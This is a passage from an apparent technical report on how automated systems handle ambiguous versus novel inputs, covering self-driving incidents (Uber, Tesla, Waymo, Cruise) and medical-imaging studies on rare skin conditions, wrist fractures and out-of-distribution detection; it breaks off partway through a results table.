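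The system took 4.4 seconds from first detection to recognize an emergency, a much longer delay than the pause. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's class changes, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allow even when it cannot avoid a crash. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

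The NTSB named the probable cause as the failure of the operator, who was looking at her phone, to watch the road, rather than the software. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Whether the software treated the woman as ambiguous or novel is partly a matter of interpretation. Switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle" looks like ambiguity, but the NTSB did not publish the label probabilities, so the software may have assigned a high probability to each label in turn. The "other" label is clearer evidence of novelty, since Uber used it for unknown objects. That label made the car less cautious, because the software assumed unknown objects stood still and ignored them unless they were directly in its path. Even a perfect novelty detector would not have helped if its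 flag had led to the same response.

### Unexpected braking in Tesla cars

Software can also brake too readily. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after owners reported that Tesla's driver-assistance software was braking for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. Complaints had risen to 758 by May 4, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data.

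NHTSA closed the investigation on June 29, 2026. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists a final count of 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents reported by Tesla, or 25,900 in total after removing duplicates, among 695,000 cars. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds even though the lane ahead was clear. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the agency identified no collisions.

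NHTSA required no action from Tesla, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

These counts come to about 3.7 incidents per 100 cars, but they are not error rates, because one car can account for several incidents and many drivers never report any. NHTSA also noticed that complaints rose around the time of news coverage and the opening of its investigation.

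The agency does not say what the software mistook for an obstacle. Many drivers mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data were consistent with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If shadows were responsible, most of these inputs were probably hard rather than novel, since shadows are common and people easily recognise them. A detector of novel inputs would then have helped little.

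The absence of crashes does not show that needless braking is harmless. Tesla's drivers could override the braking, but nobody can do that in an empty robotaxi. Calculating the break-even point between false alarms and misses also requires the number of needless stops that a more sensitive setting causes for each collision it prevents, and neither investigation provides that number.

### The San Francisco power cut

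Companies that run driverless vehicles employ remote assistants, who respond to requests from a vehicle's software but generally do not drive the vehicle. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, the driverless truck company Aurora (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might need advice. In its own letter to Markey, Waymo describes requests from its robotaxis in an "ambiguous situation", even when the software could confidently proceed. Waymo's use of "ambiguous" is broad and could include novel scenes.

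On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

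Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to California's utilities regulator. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours after noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

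KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, later misstated these figures as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is the number of stops, an average of almost two for each car in the area. Waymo also warns that ordinary traffic and congestion caused some of the stops, so the total does not measure how often a dark signal stalled a car.

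*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six identified on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews had to move, but the city documents at least four such incidents. The city thinks its records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency.

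### Why remote assistance became overloaded

Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. This ratio can work well if requests are rare and come at different times.

Suppose an assistant takes 30 seconds to handle each request, so 70 assistants can handle 140 a minute. If each of 3,000 cars normally drives for 50 minutes between requests, the assistants receive about 60 a minute, well within their capacity. Now suppose 500 of the cars are in a blackout and reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving.

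| Requests from cars in the blackout | Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At one dark signal in ten | 74 | Little or no waiting |
| At every dark signal | 250 | An average wait of about three minutes |

In the second case, the queue grows until so many cars have stopped that they send fewer new requests. If the assistants answer requests in order, cars elsewhere have to wait too. The times and request rates are invented because Waymo has not published its own. Still, the example shows how a fallback can work in a small outage and fail in a large one.

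The cars in the blackout sent their requests at about the same time because they ran the same software and met the same unusual condition. The average request rate on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to how many staff are needed during such an event. A novelty detector that flagged every snow-covered street after the first snowfall could likewise overwhelm staff, even if every flag were correct.

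Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the backlog, though the demand for help came from the software requesting confirmation in a situation it could usually handle. Other causes may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled cellular networks, and Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so helping them one at a time might not clear the road.

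Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there don't need to contact an assistant, as its product manager Chinmay Jain told a city hearing reported in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Knowing that the whole district has lost power resolves some doubt, because a signal that looks dark may be switched off or only hard to see, and a blackout makes the first explanation much more likely.

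Aurora takes another approach, requiring its trucks to remain safe if no assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. This is harder for a car already waiting at a crowded intersection.

### When the remote assistant is wrong

A remote assistant can also reply promptly but incorrectly. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car illegally passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

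The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake. The bus clearly displayed its signals, so the scene was probably unambiguous to someone with a good view, but the assistant's view may have been poor or out of date. When Chow's rule is applied, the cost of handing over a case has to include the chance that the person also gets it wrong.

Assistants cannot be blamed for all the school-bus incidents. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, and that Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars proceeding after they slowed or stopped for a bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents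 happened after the date of the update.

### Closed lanes, a hidden officer and a misclassified impact

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after some drove into closed freeway construction zones. ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. Waymo referred only to "an area of improvement" and did not say whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and chose the wrong path.

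California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after the company's cars again entered construction zones, and Waymo stopped all US freeway driving and issued another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

A second recall that month followed a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026), describing Waymo's filing, reports that the car stopped at an officer's signal, then moved forward after passing traffic hid the officer. If this account is right, the car interpreted the signal correctly but didn't use that information properly once the officer was out of view. As in Tempe, a detector that checked each moment separately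 might have found nothing wrong.

In an earlier case, on October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent, which found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Because of that error, the car pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The finding does not establish that the software treated the scene as either ambiguous or novel.

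### Why these records do not give error rates

Unlike benchmarks, road records usually give only a count of errors, often incomplete, without the number of scenes in which an error could have occurred. For example, AutoSpies' account of the closed-lane recall lists 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9, 2026. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, that would be about one incident per two million miles, but most of those miles did not pass a closed freeway lane. An engineer would need to know how many closed lanes the cars encountered to calculate the miss rate, and how often they avoided open lanes to calculate the false-alarm rate.

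The number of remote-assistance requests could be a useful measure of how often the software is uncertain. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive such help. Waymo argues that the raw number would reveal little about its software, because the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. That is a good reason to publish the outcomes along with the number, but the outcomes would not separate ambiguous scenes from novel ones unless the company also recorded why each car requested help.

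## Skin disease: rare conditions, uncertain diagnoses and the cost of each error

With collections of medical images, unlike road records, researchers know how many cases of each kind a system received. Dermatology is a demanding test because a few skin conditions are very common and hundreds are rare. Most of the rare ones have too few photographs for a classifier to learn from, but together they can make up a fifth of a clinic's cases.

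In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google tested whether a classifier could flag conditions absent from its training data. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs from ordinary cameras and a label combining several dermatologists' diagnoses. They treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as familiar and the other 199 as outliers.

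| Part of the data | Common conditions | Cases | Rare conditions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 26 | 8,854 | 68 | 1,111 |
| Validation | 26 | 1,251 | 66 | 1,082 |
| Test | 26 | 1,192 | 65 | 937 |

No rare condition appears in more than one part of the data, so none of the 65 in the test set were among the 68 used in training. Common and rare cases came from the same clinics, so a detector could not do well just by recognising that images came from a different collection, as some detectors did in Lee and Kang's tests. In a real clinic, some rare conditions would match ones used in training, so Roy and colleagues think their test may underestimate performance.

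### Hierarchical outlier detection

A simple way to use the rare training cases is to give the network one extra output for all of them. But 68 rare conditions may have little in common except being rare, which makes them hard to learn as a single class. Hierarchical outlier detection gives each one its own output:

1. The network turns each photograph into features and averages them over all the photographs of a case.
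2. A softmax layer gives a probability to each of 94 conditions, 26 common and 68 rare.
3. During training, a fine loss penalises a low probability for the correct condition.
4. A coarse loss adds up the probabilities within each group and penalises a low total for the correct group, common or rare.
5. In use, the novelty score is the total probability of the 68 rare conditions.

If $y$ is the correct condition and $g$ its group, the training loss for a case is

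$$-\log p_y - \lambda \log p_g,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the coarse loss. Suppose the network gives the correct rare condition a probability of 0.2. If the other rare conditions have 0.5 and the common ones 0.3, the coarse loss is $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36. If the 0.5 and the 0.3 change places, the coarse loss rises to 0.69, while the fine loss stays the same. The coarse loss therefore teaches the network that confusing two rare conditions is better than taking a rare one for a common one. That matters in use, when a new rare condition matches none of the 68 outputs exactly but may get a little probability from many of them.

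The score should also handle some ambiguity well. If a rash could equally be eczema or psoriasis, both common, the largest probability is 0.5 and a confidence threshold might flag it. Hierarchical outlier detection need not flag it, because the total probability of rare conditions can still be zero.

### How well it found rare conditions

Every row of this table except the last uses the same network design, which Google had first trained on a very large collection of everyday photographs.

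| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One extra output for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Separate outputs without the coarse loss | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical outlier detection, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
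| Best ensemble of five networks | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Separate outputs brought most of the gain in AUROC, and the coarse loss brought most of the gain in FPR95. The coarse loss needs a small weight. With $\lambda = 1$, AUROC fell to 0.713 and accuracy to 50.5%, because learning to tell the two groups apart made the network worse at distinguishing individual conditions.

Adding rare conditions to the training data also raised the AUROC, from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. Roy and colleagues expect further gains from adding more, though each increase was smaller than the last.

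The best ensemble combined three networks first trained on everyday photographs with two first trained on unlabelled skin photographs. Its FPR95 was still 61.4%. Roy and colleagues do not say which group they treat as positive. The ensemble either flags 61% of common cases to catch 95% of rare ones, or misses 61% of rare cases when it accepts 95% of common ones, and a clinic would struggle with either.

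The Mahalanobis distance did worst, probably because it needs a covariance matrix for 512 features and some common conditions had only about 80 training cases. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) reports an even worse result, an AUROC of about 0.40, for telling one collection of skin images from another. Tran used networks whose training deliberately hid the difference between the two collections, so the result is evidence of a problem with such training more than with skin images.

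### Results by medical risk

Dermatologists rated each rare condition in the test by the worst that could happen without treatment, because a detector that caught only the harmless ones would be of little use. The older ensemble in the table uses a single extra output for all rare conditions.

| Risk | Rare cases | AUROC, older ensemble | AUROC, best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (permanent impairment or death) | 64 | 0.816 | 0.892 |
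| Medium (injury that needs treatment) | 296 | 0.779 | 0.814 |
| Low (no injury or brief discomfort) | 577 | 0.751 | 0.833 |

The best ensemble was best at finding high-risk conditions, which is encouraging, although its score of 0.892 has a standard error of about 0.03 with only 64 cases. The risk ratings apply to conditions, not to individual patients. Hives, for example, count as high-risk because they can occasionally be fatal, so the result does not show how well the ensemble finds patients who are in danger.

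Roy and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.943 for people with the darkest skin, but that figure is based on 28 common and 18 rare cases.

### What each error costs

To choose a threshold, Roy and colleagues gave each outcome a cost.

| | System gives a diagnosis | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 0 if correct, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare condition | 1 | 0 |

The researchers set these values and a dermatologist checked them. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis erodes trust in the system, while a user who gets no diagnosis can still seek advice. They call the values rough approximations. One simplification is that missing a rare cancer carries the same penalty as missing a rare but harmless rash.

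The researchers then varied the detector's threshold and added up the costs of the errors on the test set at each setting. The total was lowest when the detector caught 92% of rare cases, and the best ensemble had a lower total than the older one at every detection rate.

Roy and colleagues did not try other costs, but the effect is easy to work out. Let $q$ be the chance that a case is rare, $e$ the chance that the diagnosis is wrong if the case is common, $r$ the cost of a needless abstention and $m$ the cost of a missed rare condition. By the general cost rule, the system should abstain when

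$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{r - e}{m}.$$

The ensemble misdiagnosed 24% of common cases. With the study's costs, the right-hand side is therefore about 0.26, so the system should abstain when the chance of a rare condition exceeds 21%.

The number of alarms this produces depends on the scores. A simple model assumes that the scores of common and rare cases follow two bell curves of equal width, separated to give an AUROC of 0.83, and that $e$ is 24% at every score. On the study's test set, the threshold that minimizes expected loss under this model gives 93% detection, close to the reported 92%, so the model is a reasonable guide to the effect of assigning different losses to the errors.

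| Share of cases that are rare | Cost of needless abstention | Cost of missed rare condition | Abstain if chance of rare exceeds | Rare cases caught | Common cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (test set) | 0.5 | 1 | 21% | 93% | 55% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1 | 21% | 74% | 24% |
| 20% | 1 | 1 | 43% | 44% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 5 | 5% | 97% | 68% |

The best threshold depends as much on the share of rare cases as on how bad each error is. Rare conditions made up 44% of the test set but only about 20% of the original collection. At 20%, the best threshold under the study's own error penalties misses a quarter of rare cases, so a clinic that copied the 92% target would raise far too many false alarms by those penalties. But if a missed rare condition is five times as bad as an ordinary misdiagnosis, the clinic should accept alarms on two thirds of its common cases.

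The study also assigns a low cost to abstention. Refusing every case in the test set would have an average cost of 0.28, compared with 0.24 at the best threshold in the model. If a needless abstention cost less than 0.24, refusing every case would be the best policy under the model, because errors alone give a diagnosis of a common condition an average cost of 0.24. Real errors probably cluster in certain cases, so a better system would use the label's probability as well as the novelty score, as the combined rejection rule does.

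### The ambiguous cases that the study left out

Roy and colleagues removed every case with several conditions or several primary diagnoses to keep the task simple. A rash that could equally be eczema or psoriasis would therefore probably not appear in the test. The study does not measure false alarms on many of the most ambiguous cases, so its results cannot confirm that hierarchical outlier detection avoids these false alarms.

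Some ambiguity remained, because dermatologists often disagree even when they favor one diagnosis overall. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), which introduced the collection, reports that in one validation set all three dermatologists gave the same primary diagnosis for 62% of acne cases, 32% of actinic keratosis cases (rough patches caused by sun damage) and only 4% of allergic contact dermatitis cases. All three conditions are common, so novelty does not explain the disagreement.

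Removing disputed cases may also change the share of malignant lesions in a test set. In *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025) found that annotators' level of agreement on a lesion's outline was linked to whether the lesion was malignant. Irregular, hard-to-trace borders are a known sign of cancer.

Dermatologists and AI systems are both less accurate on disputed cases. Rikhye et al. (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, counted a case as correct if the right condition was among the top three suggestions. On clinic cases where a panel of three dermatologists agreed, an AI system was right 82% of the time and a dermatologist 92%. Where all three panel members disagreed, the AI system was right 63% of the time and the dermatologist 62%.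 The dermatologist's apparent decline may be due more to unreliable labels than to worse diagnosis, since a panel that cannot agree does not provide a reliable answer to score against.

### Measuring accuracy when dermatologists disagree

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) addressed that problem using data from the same collection, with 419 possible conditions. Each dermatologist had listed one or more conditions in order of likelihood. The usual method gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then treats the condition with the highest total as the correct diagnosis.

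Suppose one dermatologist lists melanoma and then a mole, a second lists only melanoma, and a third lists a mole and then melanoma. Melanoma gets 2.5 points and the mole 1.5, so their shares are 62.5% and 37.5%. The usual method records "melanoma" and discards the rest.

Stutz and colleagues keep the doubt by treating the shares as an estimate:

1. They choose a reliability, which expresses how far to trust the dermatologists.
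2. They draw 1,000 plausible sets of shares from a distribution around the estimate. High reliability keeps the draws close to it and low reliability spreads them out.
3. They record the top condition in each draw. The proportion of draws won by the most frequent winner is the annotation certainty.
4. They mark the classifier against the winner of each draw and average the results.

In the example, melanoma ranks first in 77% of draws from a Dirichlet distribution with a reliability of 8, and in 99% with a reliability of 80. The usual method amounts to assuming infinite reliability. Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of values and repeat the analysis with a second statistical model designed for rankings.

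At medium reliability, the top diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of cases. Top-three accuracy for the same classifiers varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. The usual method typically overestimated accuracy. When a classifier had to match the top two or three conditions instead of just including the first, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

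In one case, six dermatologists were split mainly between melanoma and hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels. One classifier left melanoma out of its three suggestions and included the winning condition in 70% of draws. Another listed both conditions and included the winning one in every draw. The two classifiers would have scored the same if "hemangioma" had been the only correct label.

Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level. This uncertainty also affects the risk breakdown by Roy and colleagues, because whether a case is correctly labelled high-risk depends on its recorded diagnosis.

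Annotation certainty measures ambiguity only indirectly. If 10,000 dermatologists split 55% to 45% between two diagnoses, certainty about the top diagnosis would be very high, but the case would still be ambiguous. Careless labelling can also lower certainty for a case that isn't ambiguous. Stutz and colleagues discussed the least certain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to mistakes. This informal check suggests that many of these cases really are ambiguous.

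Voted labels also weaken conformal prediction. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Stutz et al. (2023) calibrated sets of skin diagnoses to cover 72% of voted labels, but coverage of the experts' own diagnoses fell short of that target by 10% on average. Calibrating with several labels drawn from the experts' opinions on each case removed the shortfall.

### A study that would join the two

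A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures both missed rare conditions and false alarms on disputed common ones. Some newer research tries to diagnose rare conditions instead of rejecting them. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 6,354 difficult cases from published reports for models that handle both images and text. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) reports better results than several other models on 564 cases from eight rare categories. Success would leave fewer novel conditions, but a system would still need to recognise the ones it could not diagnose.

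In the closest study found, *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained classifiers to separate malignant from other skin lesions and set aside 3,289 lesions that the original sources had labelled "indeterminate". All five uncertainty methods gave these lesions a higher average entropy than the ordinary test images. On the ordinary images, an ensemble's error rate fell from 7.4% to 2.5% when it passed the most uncertain fifth to a doctor.

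The test included no novel conditions. It also doesn't cleanly separate ambiguity from novelty, because the indeterminate lesions were absent from training and so may have been both. Images from one hospital show how easily the two can be confused. They had an unusual white background and the highest average entropy of any source. When the researchers changed the background to black in 16 of them, entropy fell, although the lesions were the same.

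Entropy also missed some of the worst errors, because the networks tended to be confident on images that nearly all of them got wrong. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six experienced dermatologists 190 images that a whole group of networks had misclassified and 80 that all of them had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnosis was 0.08 for the misclassified images and 0.61 for the others. They also agreed less with one another on the misclassified images, at 0.28 compared with 0.46. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, since the journal version of *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that tissue examination had confirmed the labels of 245 out of 254 difficult images. Many images that are hard for networks therefore seem to be ambiguous or misleading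 for people too, and entropy does not flag them when the network is confident.

A joint study would need the following:

- Several independent diagnoses for each case, kept separate instead of merged into one label.
- Disputed common cases in both training and test data, so that they are ambiguous without being novel.
- Rare conditions split as Roy and colleagues split them, with tissue results where possible, since dermatologists may also mistake a rare condition for a common one.
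- False-alarm rates for each level of disagreement, and results for a realistic share of rare cases.

It would also need a rule for cases that are neither clearly familiar nor clearly novel because dermatologists are divided between a common condition and a rare one. The method of Stutz and colleagues could handle such a case by counting it as rare in some draws and common in others.

Suitable data is scarce. The collection used by Stutz and colleagues is not public. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) had to simulate nine opinions for each image from typical rates of disagreement, which makes every image of a given condition equally ambiguous. The public SCIN collection includes separate diagnoses and confidence ratings from three dermatologists. But *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) kept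 only 78 of 716 cases after selecting those that all three had judged clear enough to assess and whose diagnoses could be attributed to individual dermatologists. A false-alarm rate near 50% measured on 78 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 400 disputed cases.

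## Stored scans and slides: are hard cases mistaken for novel ones?

Radiologists can sometimes check a doubtful image with a more detailed scan, which dermatologists who have only a photograph cannot do. If an X-ray leaves it unclear whether a bone is broken, a computed tomography (CT) scan shows the bone in three dimensions and usually settles the question. The original X-ray can then serve as a difficult test case with a known answer.

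### Wrist fractures that needed a CT scan

In *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection*, Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2021) trained a network on X-rays from 1,946 wrist examinations at a Finnish hospital. None of these patients had needed a CT scan. The researchers tested the network on 207 general cases and 105 challenging ones, in which the X-rays had not settled the diagnosis and doctors had ordered a CT scan. The CT scans showed a fracture in 20 of the 105. Two radiologists and two primary care physicians read the same X-rays.

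| Reader | Fractures found, general cases | Fractures found, challenging cases | Normal wrists cleared, general cases | Normal wrists cleared, challenging cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 97% | 60% | 87% | 92% |
| Radiologist 1 | 100% | 40% | 97% | 95% |
| Radiologist 2 | 99% | 40% | 100% | 96% |
| Primary care physician 1 | 99% | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| Primary care physician 2 | 92% | 60% | 97% | 64% |

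The radiologists' scores on the general cases overstate their accuracy, because they were graded against their own consensus. On the challenging cases, where they were graded against CT, each radiologist missed 12 of the 20 fractures. The network missed 8, but with so few fractures the difference could be due to chance.

The network's AUROC for telling fractured wrists from normal ones fell from 0.99 on the general cases to 0.84 on the challenging ones. It was 0.97 on the two sets combined, so a hospital that looked only at the overall figure would not have noticed the drop.

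Raisuddin and colleagues suspected that the challenging X-rays differed from the training data, so they tried to detect them as novel. They trained an ensemble of nine networks and used the variance of its predictions as the novelty score. This score separated challenging cases from general ones with an AUROC of only 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.68). If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of general cases would catch about 11% of challenging ones. Smaller ensembles did no better. The networks in the ensemble were not pretrained on everyday photographs, as the main network was, which may have weakened them.

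Whether 0.62 counts as a failure depends on what the challenging cases were. They were hard, since the network often got them wrong, but many were probably also ambiguous. Experienced radiologists missed most of the fractures, and the researchers describe some X-rays in which the fracture was not visible at all. Even an ideal reader could only give a probability for such an image.

These patients' X-rays may not have been novel, even though the training set contained no patients who had needed CT. An X-ray with an invisible fracture looks like an X-ray of a normal wrist, and the training set had 993 normal cases. Doctors mostly order CT when an examination strongly suggests a fracture that the X-ray doesn't show, so these patients may have been unusual because of a painful wrist and not because of anything in the image. If so, a perfect novelty detector given only the X-rays might also score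 close to 0.5.

The study can't settle this, because none of the challenging cases was in the training data or has enough independent expert readings to measure its ambiguity. A better test would change the training data and see which kind of uncertainty changes. Cangalovic, Thielke and Meine (2023) did this in *Comparative evaluation of uncertainty estimation and decomposition methods on liver segmentation*, with a network that outlines the liver in CT scans. They split the network's uncertainty using the mutual information formula.

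| Change | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 6 or 2 scans instead of 32 | Rose marginally | Rose |
| Enlarging the liver outlines in half the training scans | Rose substantially | Rose slightly |
| Rotating the test scans by 180 degrees | Fell slightly | Rose considerably |

The enlarged outlines imitate annotators with different habits, so the two scores moved roughly as they should. But this success was fragile. When the researchers trained with Dice loss, a common formula that rewards overlap with the correct outline, epistemic uncertainty appeared along the liver's edge, where aleatoric uncertainty had been. They had also discarded 59 of the 131 scans because of questionable annotations, which probably removed much of the natural disagreement. In the lung-nodule experiment by Kahl and colleagues, where the disagreement was natural, the two scores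 were much harder to separate.

Researchers could use the same approach for wrists by adding CT-confirmed cases to the training set and testing the ensemble on new ones. If its disagreement fell and its accuracy rose, the cases had been novel. If the ensemble still gave intermediate probabilities however many such cases it trained on, the cases were ambiguous.

### Detecting errors and detecting novelty

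A hospital may care less about why a case is difficult than about whether the system's answer is wrong. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested how well nine confidence scores could identify a classifier's errors on familiar images. The six datasets covered colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina.

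None of the scores consistently beat the simplest one, the softmax probability of the predicted label. The researchers found the same with two other network designs, although they left out three scores that took a lot of computation to train. The scores still helped separate wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. But even when the threshold was loose enough to flag 20% of correct answers, the scores missed a large share of errors on most datasets.

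Several of the scores that failed to beat softmax had outperformed it in earlier tests on novel inputs. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that progress on novelty detection doesn't necessarily carry over to error detection. They did not test novelty detection themselves, so their conclusion is based on comparing their results with other researchers' results on different images.

The conclusion also makes sense in theory, because a hard case can look typical of the training data. Softmax probabilities can still help detect errors on such cases, even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as they rank cases correctly. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated models that give the same answers. The first model's confidence equals its true chance of being correct, $c$. The second model's confidence is $0.9 + 0.1c$, so it is always at least 90%. The average gap between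 confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, yet both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors, because the second formula doesn't change the order of the cases. A hospital would only need to set a different threshold for each model.

A confidence score is easy to overrate when the model that produces it is also more accurate. An ensemble made more accurate diagnoses than a single network on all six datasets, so fewer errors remained among the cases it accepted. But it was not consistently better at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers. If a study reports only the error rate after rejection, readers can't tell whether an improvement comes from better diagnoses or a better confidence score.

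In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, presented at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI in 2025, Wong, Christensen and colleagues tested both abilities on the same images. They built detectors on a classifier that sorts fetal ultrasound images by the part shown (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax), and on networks trained for other tasks, such as identifying the mother's weight group or which of three scanner models took the image. They trained 160 networks, five for each combination of four tasks and eight uncertainty methods.

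Detectors built on scanner recognition were nearly always the best at spotting images from another hospital and lower-quality images from less advanced scanners in Africa. The body-part networks were by far the best at spotting images of other body parts taken at the original hospital. For other body parts at the second hospital, scanner recognition was slightly better, perhaps because some of those images came from different probes.

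The ranking changed when the researchers used the scores to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain. On images from both outside sources, its remaining answers were generally more accurate when it abstained based on the body-part networks' uncertainty than when it used the scanner networks' uncertainty. A network trained to recognise scanners gives a high novelty score to a clear brain image from an unfamiliar scanner, although the body-part classifier may well label it correctly.

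Wong and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a detector by its purpose. If a hospital wants to know when its incoming images have changed enough to require retraining, the scanner-based detector is the better choice. If it wants to decide which patients' images a doctor should check, it should measure how accurate the automatic answers are on the remaining images.

### What novelty detectors pick up in medical images

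*OpenMIBOOD*, by Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), is the broadest of these comparisons, covering 24 detectors and 14 datasets across three tasks. The first is to tell dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue on microscope slides. The second is to identify the instrument in a frame of gallbladder surgery. The third is to tell brains with Alzheimer's disease from healthy ones in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans.

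The table gives the AUROC for novel images that are fairly similar to the familiar ones, such as slides of other tumours or brain scans of stroke patients. The last column shows the average share of these novel images that a detector missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans | Novel images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 12% |
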